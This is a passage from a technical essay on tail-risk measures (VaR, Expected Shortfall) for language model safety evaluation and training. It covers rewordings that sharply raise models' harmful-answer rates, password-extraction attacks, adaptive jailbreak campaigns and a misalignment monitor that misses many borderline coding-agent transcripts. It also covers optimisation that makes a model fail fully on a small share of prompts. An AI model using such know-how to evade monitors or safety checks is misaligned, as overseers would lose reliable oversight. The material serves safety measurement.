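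The dual form also implies that a tail meant to protect against changes in traffic should contain prompts, scored by their average harm, rather than individual outputs. A change in traffic can make a prompt more common, but it doesn't change the share of the model's answers to that prompt that are harmful. *Distributionally Robust Losses* accordingly averages the loss for each input before looking for the worst subgroup. For example, the earlier model A has a query risk of 0.0001 on every prompt. Its ES at 0.999 is 0.1 over all outputs together, but no change in the mix of prompts can raise its harm rate above 0.0001, which is its ES over prompts.

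### Correcting the level

The dual form limits the average harm in deployment, but a developer may want a limit on VaR or ES there. Suppose that no case becomes more than *c* times as common. Then VaR or ES at level *p* in deployment is at most the same measure on the evaluation at the stricter level

$$p'=1-\frac{1-p}{c}$$

For *p* = 0.99 and *c* = 5, the stricter level is 0.998.

For VaR, the evaluation cases that score above VaR at *p*′ make up at most (1−*p*)/*c* of the total. In deployment they make up at most *c* times as much, which is 1−*p*, and so VaR at *p* is no higher. For ES, the minimisation formula gives, for any threshold *t*,

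$$\mathrm{ES}_p^{\text{dep}}\le t+\frac{E_{\text{dep}}(L-t)_+}{1-p}\le t+\frac{c\,E_{\text{eval}}(L-t)_+}{1-p}$$

With the best *t*, the right-hand side equals the evaluation's ES at *p*′. Only cases that score above *t* contribute to these averages, so only increases in how often those cases occur matter. If requests for pasta recipes become 50 times as common and the model handles them all safely, the developer can ignore the change.

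*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), an earlier review with the same main title as the 2024 survey, describes similar corrections for a family of distances between distributions. But many of these corrections don't work at the low failure rates that matter for safety. In *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024) compared several of the distances on 25 normal distributions, with means from −1 to 1 and standard deviations from 1 to 2. For each distance, they found the central distribution that minimized the largest distance to any of the 25. They then asked how rare failures had to be under that central distribution to guarantee a failure rate of at most 1% under all 25.

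The correction based on a limit on how much more common any case becomes in deployment reduced the tail fraction from 1% to 0.49%, because no case became more than 2.05 times as common. The correction based on total variation distance subtracts that distance from the tail fraction. The distance was 0.24 and the tail fraction was 0.01, so the corrected fraction was 0 and the design could not allow any failures.

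To keep *c* low, Heinlein and colleagues needed a central distribution that was wider than any of the 25. Similarly, a developer can evaluate a language model on a larger share of risky prompts than it expects in use. Suppose questions about overdoses make up 0.1% of expected traffic but could rise to 0.5%. If they also make up 0.1% of the evaluation, *c* has to be at least 5. These questions no longer require a correction if the evaluation raises their share to 0.5%.

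The correction also requires more data. With 1,000 prompts, only two lie in the tail at 0.998, so a developer who wants ten there needs 5,000. *c* is hard to establish because it depends on the harmful type of prompt that the evaluation most underrepresents, and developers know the frequencies of rare types least accurately.

### VaR with a margin

The level correction works for VaR as well as ES, so a developer could keep VaR and add a margin. A VaR of 0.3 at 0.998 means at most 0.2% of evaluation prompts score above 0.3. If *c* is at most 5, no more than 1% of real prompts will score above 0.3. The developer would still only have to rank harms, which is VaR's main advantage.

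The idea has a long history in optimisation, where researchers minimise the highest VaR over a set of plausible distributions instead of VaR under a single estimate. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) is a recent example. The special setting in which Embrechts and colleagues found VaR to be robust, their Proposition 5, is a simple case of this approach. The investor may take a loss between 0 and a constant *m* in each outcome, and she minimises the highest VaR that can result if no outcome moves by more than *ε*. They assume that larger values of *X* are less likely and that the market pays more for bearing losses there. Her best position is then

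$$g(x)=\begin{cases}m & \text{if } x>\mathrm{VaR}_p(X)+\varepsilon\\ q & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where *q* is the lowest worst-case VaR she can reach. A small error in the distribution no longer takes her across the jump.

However, the jump remains just beyond the margin. If *X* is exponential with mean 1 and *p* = 0.99, VaR of *X* is 4.605. A margin of 0.1 moves the jump to 4.705, which 0.905% of losses exceed. The true *θ* can now be about 2% below the investor's estimate before VaR jumps to *m*, whereas any overestimate was enough without the margin. Embrechts and colleagues call such positions "highly undesirable" and warn that they remain very exposed to model errors if *ε* is small. They also call their results on this question exploratory, because few problems of this kind have explicit solutions.

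The same happens in the language-model example where the average harm can't fall below 0.02. A developer who allows for *c* = 5 and minimises VaR at 0.998 should let the model score 1 on 0.2% of prompts and about 0.018 on the rest.

| Share of real traffic on which the model scores 1 | Average score | VaR at 0.99 | ES at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2%, as in the evaluation | 0.0200 | 0.0180 | 0.214 |
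| 1.0%, five times as much | 0.0279 | 0.0180 | 1 |
| 1.1%, five and a half times as much | 0.0288 | 1 | 1 |

The margin helps. The model gives up on 0.2% of prompts instead of 1%, and it gains less from this, since its VaR of 0.018 is not far below the 0.02 of an even spread. With *c* = 100, the best VaR would be 0.0199, and an imperfect search might well miss such a small advantage. But the developer has to guess *c*, and VaR gives no protection if the guess is slightly too low.

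ES with a margin fails more gradually. The worst 0.1% of cases can't contain more total harm than the worst 0.2%, so halving the tail fraction at most doubles ES. In general, if harmful cases grow *k* times more than the developer allowed for, ES in deployment is at most *k* times the developer's calculated limit. Growth by a factor of 5.5 instead of 5 raises that limit by at most 10%, while VaR in the table rises from 0.018 to 1. The developer would also have had a warning before release, because the margin-tuned model's ES at 0.998 is already 1 on the evaluation.

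### How much a change of wording matters

These bounds assume that the developer can say what counts as the same case. If a case is an exact string of text, an evaluation with a few thousand fixed prompts shares almost no cases with what users will type. The distance *d* is then close to 1, and *c* has no finite value. The developer therefore has to group prompts, for instance by what they ask for, and hope that the model treats all prompts in a group alike.

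The rewording experiment in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* suggests that it often doesn't. Angell and colleagues asked xAI's Grok-3 for 25 rewordings of each of 313 harmful requests. Grok-3 refused four requests because of biological hazards, which left 309 requests and 7,725 rewordings. The rewordings mostly kept the original meaning.

Like Phi-4, whose query risk jumped from one in a million to 0.19, two other models became much riskier when the same request was reworded. The worst rewording raised query risk from about one in eight million to 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.0002 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B. For a different request, Phi-4's query risk rose from five in a trillion to 0.0015. To check the estimates, the experimenters took 100 requests and drew 100 ordinary samples for each wording. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one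 harmful answer.

| Model | Original wording | Worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The right-hand column shows the worst of 25 attempts, so it overstates the risk from a typical user who asks once. But it fairly represents what many users, each with their own wording, will encounter between them.

The experiment also suggests that limits based on distances such as the Wasserstein distance are probably of little use for unseen wordings. These distances measure how far cases have to move, so a slightly reworded prompt counts as close to the original even if the evaluation did not contain it. If the harm score never changes by more than *K* per unit of distance, ES changes by at most *K*/(1−*p*) times the Wasserstein distance. This limit is useful when *K* is small, but *K* is large when a paraphrase can raise query risk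 from one in eight million to 0.28.

Angell and colleagues had more success in predicting risk for unseen wordings from a random sample of wordings. They put 30% of the rewordings into an evaluation set and treated the other 70% as deployment. If *F*(*τ*) is the share of evaluation prompts with a query risk of at most *τ*, the forecast chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds *τ* is

$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

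The forecasts agreed well with the deployment set at a range of thresholds. However, the random split gave the evaluation and deployment sets the same distribution, and nearly every request had some of its 25 rewordings in each. The test therefore covers new wordings of familiar requests and provides little evidence about new kinds of request. The formula also gives no chance of exceeding the highest risk in the evaluation, although the worst rewording had a 70% chance of landing in the deployment set. A developer who wants to estimate the chance of higher risks needs an extrapolation like that of Jones and colleagues.

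### When a type of failure is missing from the evaluation

Shift also causes problems for extrapolation. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues are usually too high, which is safer than being too low, and Schwarzer and Niekum calculate the size of this error in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*. If the tail is exponential and the deployment set is 100 times the size of the evaluation set, the forecast maximum is too high by an average of about 1.5 times the tail's mean excess.

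The dangerous error arises when some failures belong to a separate, rare type. Suppose a share *r* of prompts is of this type, the evaluation has *m* prompts, and deployment has *N*. The probability that the type is absent from the evaluation but occurs in deployment is

$$(1-r)^m\left[1-(1-r)^N\right]\approx e^{-mr}\left(1-e^{-Nr}\right)$$

If a rare type of prompt occurs at a rate of *r* = 1 in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that it will be absent from an evaluation of 1,000 prompts but appear in a deployment of 100,000. The forecast then uses only ordinary prompts. If the worst prompt of the rare type is more harmful than the worst ordinary one, the forecast omits the whole difference. Fitting the line to more than ten scores, or fitting a generalised Pareto distribution instead, doesn't help, because neither adds information about the missing type.

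Schwarzer and Niekum propose training a model so that its failures become easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a pool of prompts into a small evaluation set and a larger deployment set, forecast the deployment set's highest scores from the evaluation set, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error. On its own, this training often made the model more predictable by making it worse, because raising the risk of many prompts can also reduce the forecast error. They therefore blocked any adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising a prompt's risk.

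Their first experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. Its instructions contained a one-word password it was never to reveal, and the risk score was the probability that the password would be the next thing it wrote. For each password, 1,870 prompts tried to extract it. Six of them, about 0.3%, were strong attacks found by a search algorithm, and the rest were milder and handwritten. An evaluation set of 44 prompts contained an average of 0.14 strong attacks, and a deployment set of 891 contained about three. In each of ten runs, the experimenters trained on 33 passwords and tested on seven others.

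On the test passwords, forecast training reduced the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt (on a logarithmic scale) by a factor of about 60. A simple correction to the forecasts afterwards increased this to 75. Three alternatives each reduced the error by a factor of less than 20: training the model directly to keep the password secret, correcting the forecasts without training, and combining direct training with the correction. Direct training and forecast training were equally good at preventing leaks, and each lowered the worst leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. But forecast training changed the model's behaviour in ordinary conversations less than a hundredth as much as direct training did.

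In the second experiment, an agent had to cross an 8×8 grid to reach a goal. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15% were full of them. The risk score was regret, the reward the agent lost compared with the best possible route. Each evaluation set had 96 layouts and each deployment set had 1,920, so the evaluation again usually contained no trap-filled layouts. The table gives averages over 30 runs, relative to the agent before this training.

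| Method | Worst regret | Reduction in forecast error | Reduction after a simple correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | unchanged | none | 6 times |
| Direct training | divided by 2.6 | 15 times | 26 times |
| Forecast training | divided by 3.5 | 14 times | 52 times |

Both experiments are small, and the benefit may shrink in larger models. In three runs of the password experiment with Qwen3-8B, the method reduced the forecast error by a factor of only 1.4, or 1.65 with the correction, partly because the forecasts were already better. The more basic limitation is that the training pools contained the rare type. The model learned to resist strong attacks on new passwords after training on strong attacks on other passwords. A developer can use this method against a type of failure that is too rare to show up reliably in a small evaluation, but not against one that nobody has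 thought of.

### Prompts that no reweighting can reach

When developers know how real traffic differs from the evaluation, they can reweight the scores to match. If medical questions make up 2% of the evaluation and 6% of real traffic, each medical score counts three times. But reweighting can't account for a type of prompt that is absent from the evaluation, because it has no scores to reweight. Heinlein and colleagues therefore assume that the evaluation distribution covers every case that can occur in deployment.

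The dual form of ES also fails to account for prompts missing from the evaluation. Suppose a developer tests a model only in English, and it scores 0 on every prompt. Its ES is 0 at every level, and so is its worst average over all reweighted mixes. If 0.5% of real traffic is in a language in which the model always scores 1, ES at 0.99 in deployment is 0.5. The bound based on total variation distance covers this case because it allows for the maximum score on the traffic that differs. With *d* = 0.005, it allows an ES of up to 0.5.

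A developer can combine the two approaches. Let *u* be the share of real traffic that belongs to no type in the evaluation, and suppose that everything else becomes at most *c* times as common. If *u* is smaller than the tail fraction, the worst case is that all the unseen prompts score 1 and take up part of the tail, so

$$\mathrm{ES}_p^{\text{dep}}\le\frac{u}{1-p}+\left(1-\frac{u}{1-p}\right)\mathrm{ES}_{p''}^{\text{eval}}\qquad\text{with}\quad p''=1-\frac{1-p-u}{c}$$

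For *p* = 0.99, *c* = 5 and *u* = 0.001, *p*″ is 0.9982, and ES in deployment is at most 0.1 plus 0.9 times the evaluation's ES at that level. The guaranteed limit on ES therefore can't be below 0.1, even for a model with a perfect evaluation. VaR in deployment is at most the evaluation's VaR at *p*″, which can be 0. VaR's limit looks better only because VaR ignores the worst 1% of prompts, which can include all the unseen ones.

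*u* can be estimated from a sample of real traffic, but not from the evaluation. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen prompts from a beta test and find none of an unfamiliar type, they can be 95% confident that *u* was at most 0.1% during the test. This bound assumes that they can recognise unfamiliar types, which may be difficult if a prompt looks ordinary to a person but is unfamiliar to the model.

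## When prompts are chosen by an adversary or scores are corrupted

The bounds on shift do not depend on why traffic changes, but the reason matters when someone is working against the model or its evaluation. Testers may have picked the evaluation prompts because they make models fail, attackers may keep trying after release until something works, and some harm scores may be wrong because of tampering or judge error. People call all three "adversarial", but they need different corrections.

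### Evaluation sets built to find failures

Red-teaming means searching for prompts that make a model misbehave. It finds failures efficiently, but the resulting set of prompts is far harder than real traffic, so its score quantiles differ from those in deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 produced disallowed output on 17.8% of a set of deliberately difficult harassment prompts. On prompts representative of real use, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of the model's turns would break the harassment policy.

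A developer who knows the traffic can correct for this by reweighting. Each prompt gets a weight *w*, the share of its type in real traffic divided by the share of its type in the evaluation. To find weighted VaR, the developer goes down the scores from the highest and adds up the weights until they exceed a share 1−*p* of the total. The score at that point is VaR. Weighted ES comes from the minimisation formula with a weighted average in place of the plain one:

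$$\widehat{\mathrm{ES}}_p=\min_t\left[\,t+\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(L_i-t)_+}{(1-p)\sum_i w_i}\,\right]\qquad\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size *n*<sub>eff</sub> is roughly the number of equally weighted prompts that would estimate an average with the same precision.

Suppose an evaluation has 500 attack-like prompts and 500 ordinary ones. The model's output scores 1 on 100 of the attack-like prompts and 0 on everything else. If attack-like prompts make up 0.1% of real traffic, each has a weight of 0.002 and each ordinary prompt has a weight of 1.998. The 20% failure rate on attack-like prompts then becomes an overall failure rate of 0.02%.

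| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 10% | 0.02% |
| VaR at 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| ES at 0.99 | 1 | 0.02 |

Oversampling attacks gives a precise estimate of their contribution. The standard error is about 9% of the estimate, and a plain sample of traffic would need about 625,000 prompts to match that. The estimate is now less certain for ordinary prompts, which carry almost all the weight. The effective sample size is 501, and it would be 50 with 950 attack-like prompts and 50 ordinary ones. One harmful output among the 500 ordinary prompts would raise weighted ES from 0.02 to 0.22. Even if there were none, the 95% upper confidence bound on the harm rate for ordinary prompts would be 0.6%, which is 30 times the contribution from attacks.

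Kaur points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) that benchmarks of this kind often contain many variations on a modest number of templates. Outputs for the same template tend to succeed or fail together. If each template has *m* variations and outcomes within a template have correlation *ρ*, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1+(*m*−1)*ρ*. With 25 variations and a correlation of 0.1, the 500 attack-like prompts are equivalent to about 147 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 9% to 16%.

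### When the share of attacks is unknown

The weights depend on how common attacks are in real traffic, and outsiders have little data on this. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic and thinks that building one matters more than enlarging the benchmarks. In the example, if attack-like prompts make up a share *s* of traffic, ES at 0.99 is 20*s*, up to a maximum of 1 at *s* = 5%. A developer who knows only that *s* lies between 0.01% and 1% can report an ES between 0.002 and 0.2. VaR is 0 throughout that range and jumps to 1 just above 5%. That threshold is worth reporting, but the constant 0 below it doesn't mean that the risk is known precisely. The share *s* can also change, because news of an attack that works will bring more people to try it.

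Reweighting by type also assumes that the test prompts of each type are typical of that type, which they often aren't. OpenAI built its difficult set around cases that its existing models handled badly. Its two harassment figures would agree if about 0.3% of traffic were as hard as the test set and the rest caused no harassment, but nobody knows that share in advance. OpenAI's safety overview for the newer GPT-6 Astra likewise compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging requests from production and from human red-teaming.

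A developer with access to past conversations can avoid using the weights. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often a judge found misbehaviour. They compared these forecasts with the rates after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. For types of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13, which is close to chance.

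Forecasts from the replays were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but one was too low by a factor of 21. Averaged over all categories, they were no better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. The researchers set the threshold for detecting a new misbehaviour at about three in 100,000 turns, so a one-in-a-million harm would go undetected. Replays and red-teaming therefore work best together, because replays show how common each type of prompt is and how the model handles ordinary use, while red-teaming measures failure rates on types too rare to appear often in a replay.

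Outsiders can use public conversations instead. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that misbehaviour rates measured on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate in 95% of cases. Such estimates are too rough for a limit on Expected Shortfall but good enough to distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from one in a million.

### Attackers who try many times

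An attacker can send *k* prompts and keep the worst output. Suppose for now that each try is an independent random draw from the evaluation distribution. The worst score is at most *x* only if all *k* scores are, which has probability *P*(*L* ≤ *x*)<sup>*k*</sup>. This reaches *p* when *P*(*L* ≤ *x*) reaches *p*<sup>1/*k*</sup>, so VaR for the worst of *k* tries is the single-try VaR at a higher level:

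$$\mathrm{VaR}_p(\max(L_1,\dots,L_k))=\mathrm{VaR}_{p^{1/k}}(L)$$

For ES there is an upper limit. The amount by which the worst score exceeds a threshold *t* is never more than the sum of the amounts by which the individual scores exceed it. Its average is therefore at most *k* times the single-try average, and the level correction from the previous section applies with *c* = *k*:

$$\mathrm{ES}_p(\max(L_1,\dots,L_k))\le\mathrm{ES}_{1-(1-p)/k}(L)$$

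This limit holds even if the tries are not independent, as long as each one, taken alone, follows the evaluation distribution. The table starts from *p* = 0.99. The last column is for the VaR-tuned model that scores 1 on 1% of prompts.

| Tries | Single-try level for VaR | Single-try level for ES | Prompts needed to put ten scores in the ES tail | Chance of hitting the sacrificed 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
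| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.998995 | 0.999 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.9998995 | 0.9999 | 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.99998995 | 0.99999 | 1,000,000 | over 99.9% |

An attacker who tries 100 random prompts has a 63% chance of getting the worst possible output from the VaR-tuned model. The ES-tuned model scores 0.02 on every prompt, so the worst of 100 tries is still 0.02.

That comparison treats 0.02 as a severity, meaning that every output is slightly harmful. If the scores are query risks, 0.02 means that one output in 50 is fully harmful, and the ES-tuned model loses its advantage against random tries. Both models then give a harmful output in 2% of tries on average, so an attacker has an 87% chance of succeeding within 100 tries against either. The remaining difference is that the VaR-tuned model, like model B earlier, has prompts that produce a harmful output every time.

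Repeating a single request can also change both measures a lot. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, the safest of the five models, Olmo-3-7B, gave a harmful answer to one of 313 requests when it gave only its most likely answer. With 10,000 samples per request, 17.9% of requests drew at least one harmful answer. If a request scores 1 when any of its answers is harmful and 0 otherwise, the extra samples raise VaR at 0.95 from 0 to 1 and ES from about 0.06 to 1. The model is the same in both cases, so a limit on either measure means little unless the developer states how many tries per request the limit covers.

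### Attackers who search

Real attackers learn from each refusal instead of drawing prompts at random, so their later attempts no longer follow the evaluation distribution and neither formula applies. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 messages, each chosen in light of the last answer, has run one trial, not 100. The natural unit is then the whole campaign, scored by its worst output. OpenAI's jailbreak test for GPT-5.5 partly takes this approach. It uses conversations in which the attacker probes, adapts and escalates, and it reports the model's worst-case success rate in resisting. But campaigns are expensive, and a developer who can afford only 20 can't estimate the 0.99 quantile over campaigns.

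A few campaigns can still be informative if they separate safe models from unsafe ones. In Kaur's example, a procedure breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, so a failed campaign is nine times as likely if the model is acceptable (0.9 against 0.1). If the procedure would break the acceptable model 85% of the time, that ratio drops to 1.5 (0.15 against 0.1), and the developer learns little from a failed campaign.

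As with untested languages, neither VaR nor ES limits the harm from prompts outside the tested range, and an attacker needs to find only one harmful prompt there. ES tuning does at least keep training from sacrificing safety on some group of prompts that an attacker could then exploit.

### Wrong scores

Changing a share *e* of the scores affects the distribution in the same way as replacing that share of the traffic, so the same bounds apply. ES moves by at most *e*/(1−*p*), and VaR stays between the original VaR at *p*−*e* and at *p*+*e*. With 1,000 outputs and *p* = 0.99, someone who can change ten scores can fake or hide the entire worst 1%. For the VaR-tuned model, where exactly ten outputs score 1 and the others score 0.0101, wrongly scoring one more output as 1 raises VaR from 0.0101 to 1.

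An ordinary judge's mistakes can do as much damage as tampering. Suppose that 0.1% of outputs are harmful, and the judge flags all of them along with 1% of the harmless ones. Among 100,000 outputs, it flags 100 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so about 91% of the flagged outputs are false alarms.

The worst 1% of scores then consists entirely of flagged outputs, and most of the training signal comes from the judge's mistakes. The true ES at 0.99 is 0.1, but the measured ES is 1. If the developer removed every real harm, the judge would still flag 1,000 outputs, so measured ES would stay at 1. Measured VaR would fall from 1 to 0, but only because the false-alarm rate in this example happens to equal the tail fraction. The plain average would fall from 1.10% to 1.00%, a small change in the right direction.

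Judges sometimes mark permitted outputs as harmful. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on OpenAI's difficult prompts about hate, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that the drop came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, but its policies allow such translations. Training against that judge would have taught the model to refuse them.

Judges also miss real problems, especially near the boundary between grades. OpenAI used a monitor that rates misaligned behaviour by coding agents from 0 to 4. The monitor gave a rating of at least 3 in 97.6% of cases on 21 real transcripts that people had rated 3, but in only 69% on 63 borderline transcripts. Such errors matter most for a VaR close to a grade boundary.

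Correcting the harm rate is easy if the developer knows the false-alarm rate *f* and the judge misses nothing:

$$h=\frac{\text{share flagged}-f}{1-f}$$

In the example this gives (0.01099 − 0.01)/0.99 = 0.001, the true rate. But a developer who believes *f* is 0.9% instead of 1% gets 0.2%, twice the true rate. Measuring *f* that precisely takes a great deal of human checking. The formula also corrects only the overall rate, but training requires identifying which flagged outputs are harmful.

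Having a second judge check the flagged outputs helps with that. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it clears all but about ten of the 999 false alarms, and 91% of the outputs that both judges flag are harmful. But two judges built on similar models may well share mistakes, such as objecting to the same translations. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study of red-teaming practitioners, describes one who ran three evaluators side by side: a keyword search, the StrongREJECT judge and one of his own. Others had trouble classifying outputs that were only partly harmful, so even human review won't settle every case.

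### Learning from corrupted feedback

Errors like these do more damage when a developer trains on the tail. Mulumudi and colleagues calculate how a tiny amount of contamination changes the model that minimises ES. A case below the threshold has no direct influence on training, while the influence of a case above it is multiplied by 1/(1−*p*). At *p* = 0.99, a false alarm in the tail has 100 times the influence it would have in training on the average. A harmful output that the judge misses drops out of the tail and has no direct influence.

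Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, prove a guarantee for learning under such corruption. In each of *K* rounds, the learner acts and a person compares the result with a fixed reference. An adversary sees the person's answers and may reverse up to *C* of them. The learner tries to maximise ES in terms of reward. Its total shortfall against the best possible behaviour grows no faster than

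$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{1-p}}+\frac{d\,C}{\kappa\,(1-p)}$$

apart from constants and logarithms. Here *d* is the number of features that determine the reward, and *κ* measures how clearly people's answers reflect a difference in reward. At *p* = 0.99, the cost of honest noise is ten times what it would be for training on the average, and the cost of each reversed answer is 100 times as high. Dividing the second term by *K* gives the shortfall per round. It is proportional to the corrupted share *C*/*K* divided by 1−*p*, the same dependence as in the bound for altered scores.

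Before each answer arrives, their method gives less weight to the comparison if the learner knows little about the features involved, because a false answer does the most damage there. In a small simulated problem with nine options, 6,000 rounds and 20 reversed answers, the weighting roughly halved the total shortfall under all four attacks they tried, compared with the same method without weights. A learner that ignored corruption sometimes had an even smaller shortfall, but with enough reversed answers its confidence range no longer contained the true reward.

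The assumptions are far from the conditions of language-model training. The reward has to be a weighted sum of known features, and the learner needs an upper limit on the number of reversed answers and must compute the best plan exactly. The experiments also used a tail of 20%, not 1%. The result is more useful as a warning about how much harder the problem gets as *p* grows than as a method to apply.

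### Robust estimates can delete the real harms

Statisticians usually deal with corrupted data by limiting the influence of extreme values. Mulumudi and colleagues do this by splitting the sample into blocks, capping large losses, averaging within each block and taking the median of the block averages. They assume that the losses have a finite moment of order 1+*λ*, with *λ* at most 1, and that the adversary corrupts a share *ε* of the data, choosing which points without seeing their values. The error due to corruption is then at most proportional to *ε*<sup>*λ*/(1+*λ*)</sup>/(1−*p*). They say that the method isn't directly implementable in high dimensions, so it can't yet be used on a neural network.

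The method is designed for losses of unlimited size, so a developer gains little from it when scores lie between 0 and 1. Even in the best case, *λ* = 1, its error can grow with the square root of *ε*, whereas altered scores move the ordinary plug-in ES by at most *ε*/(1−*p*).

Taking the median of block averages would also hide rare harms. Suppose a model scores 1 on three of 1,000 prompts and 0 on the rest, so its plug-in ES at 0.99 is 0.3. If the developer splits the prompts into 20 blocks, at most three blocks contain a failure, so the median block average and the estimated ES are both 0. The method is meant to remove false alarms in this way, but it would remove three real harms too, because their scores would be the same.

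Trimmed ES, which Cont and colleagues suggested, has the same problem because it leaves out the most extreme scores. You and Liu (2026), in *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression*, studied this measure for fitting curves to data. They proved that the fitted curve is robust in Hampel's sense if and only if the largest losses are left out. They also bounded the error when an adversary alters part of the sample, and found little benefit in filtering out unusual inputs first. But their inputs and losses have no upper limit. On a scale that ends at 1, plug-in ES is robust in Hampel's sense without trimming.

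The purposes also differ, because a safety evaluation exists to find extreme losses, while someone fitting a curve wants the pattern in most of the data and can treat those losses as a nuisance. In the judge example, real harms and false alarms both score 1, so leaving out the top 1% of outputs removes about 91% of each.

Trimmed ES ignores the scores it trims, so using it as a training target also restores a small version of VaR's blind spot. For the earlier model whose average harm can't fall below 0.02, if a developer trims the top 0.1% of scores, what remains of ES at 0.99 is lowest when the model scores 1 on 0.1% of prompts and about 0.019 on the others. Trimmed ES is then 0.019, while full ES is 0.117. If the prompts that score 1 become 10% more common, trimmed ES rises only to 0.030, so it doesn't jump as VaR does.

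It is safer to discard a score because there is evidence that it is wrong than because it is high. In the judge example, people would need to read the 1,099 flagged outputs, out of 100,000, to separate the 100 real harms from the false alarms, which is feasible for most developers. If they can't read them all, they can estimate the share of false alarms from a random sample. Ni and Lai's weights are a compromise because they depend on how unfamiliar a comparison is rather than how bad the outcome was. However, rare harms may also be unfamiliar, and would then lose weight along with the errors.

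### Worst cases missing from the data

Whoever assembles the evaluation can leave prompts out, which can have the same effect as trimming. If they leave out the worst share *d* of prompts, ES at level *p* on the rest is the average of the original quantiles from *p*(1−*d*) to 1−*d*. Suppose a model scores 1 on 0.1% of prompts and 0 on the others. Leaving out that 0.1% lowers ES at 0.99 from 0.1 to 0, while VaR at 0.99 is 0 with or without them.

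People often have harmless reasons for such omissions. Kaur describes a set of 2,100 Chinese questions from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. The set's makers removed questions with highly sensitive keywords so that commercial models' filters would accept it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues left out temporary chats and conversations with attached files, though users who want to hide something may prefer temporary chats. In *Estimating Tail Risks*, the four requests that Grok-3 refused to reword are 1.3% of the total, more than the entire 1% tail at *p* = 0.99.

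A developer who knows how many prompts are missing can assume the worst and score each of them as 1. With four prompts missing, the upper limit on ES at *p* = 0.99 is then 1, whatever the other 309 score. At *p* = 0.95, the limit is at least 0.26.

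## Training a model against each target

A language model chooses its words by random sampling, so a developer can't lower an answer's harm score by differentiating it directly. Reinforcement learning works on the probabilities of answers instead. If *π*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, the gradient of the average harm score with respect to the model's parameters is

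$$\nabla E(L)=E\left[\,L\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\,\right]$$

The developer samples answers, gives each a harm score *L*, and adjusts the parameters to make harmful answers less likely in proportion to their scores. Training on ES or VaR follows the same procedure but replaces *L* with a different weight.

### Optimising ES

For ES, the weight is the amount by which an answer exceeds the threshold *t*, which equals VaR:

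$$\nabla \mathrm{ES}_p=\frac{1}{1-p}\,E\left[\,(L-t)_+\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\,\right]$$

This follows from the minimisation formula. The bracket there is flat at the best *t*, so the developer can hold *t* fixed while changing the model. Each round of training then has three steps:

1. Sample a batch of answers and score them.
2. Set *t* to the batch's plug-in VaR, or update a running estimate of it.
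3. Make every answer above *t* less likely, in proportion to its excess.

A running estimate *t* is steadier because it draws on many batches. It rises when more than a fraction 1−*p* of the batch scores above *t*, and falls when a smaller fraction does.

Answers at or below *t* have a weight of 0, which wastes most of the data. With *p* = 0.99 and a batch of 128 answers, the plug-in VaR is the second-highest score, so a single answer determines the update. The developer would have to sample about 2,600 answers per round to get 26 into the tail.

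*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes two more problems. The update uses only the worst attempts, so it discourages bad answers without showing the model what a good one looks like, a problem Greenberg and colleagues had earlier called "blindness to success". The gradient also vanishes when all the scores in the tail are equal, because none of them exceeds *t*. With yes/no marks, this happens whenever harmful answers fill the whole tail, so the developer has to start with the average or a larger tail and narrow the tail later.

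### Using the answers that ES discards

One remedy is to keep every answer but change the scores. Luo and Delage describe a method by Mead and colleagues called return capping, which for harm scores amounts to replacing each *L* with the larger of *L* and *t*, then training on the average as usual. This maximum equals *t* + (*L*−*t*)₊, so for a fixed *t* the method also minimises ES. Training algorithms normally compare each answer with the batch average, which makes the harmless answers slightly more likely, so the model learns from them too.

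Greenberg and colleagues sampled difficult situations more often. Luo and Delage object that this requires control over the randomness of the environment. The objection is weaker for language models, because the developer picks the training prompts and can include a larger number of risky ones, giving each a smaller weight to compensate.

The method that Luo and Delage propose combines ES with VaR. With a weight *ω* between 0 and 1, and written for harm scores, it minimises

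$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{ES}_p+\omega\cdot\frac{1}{1-p}\int_p^1\mathrm{VaR}_s\,ds$$

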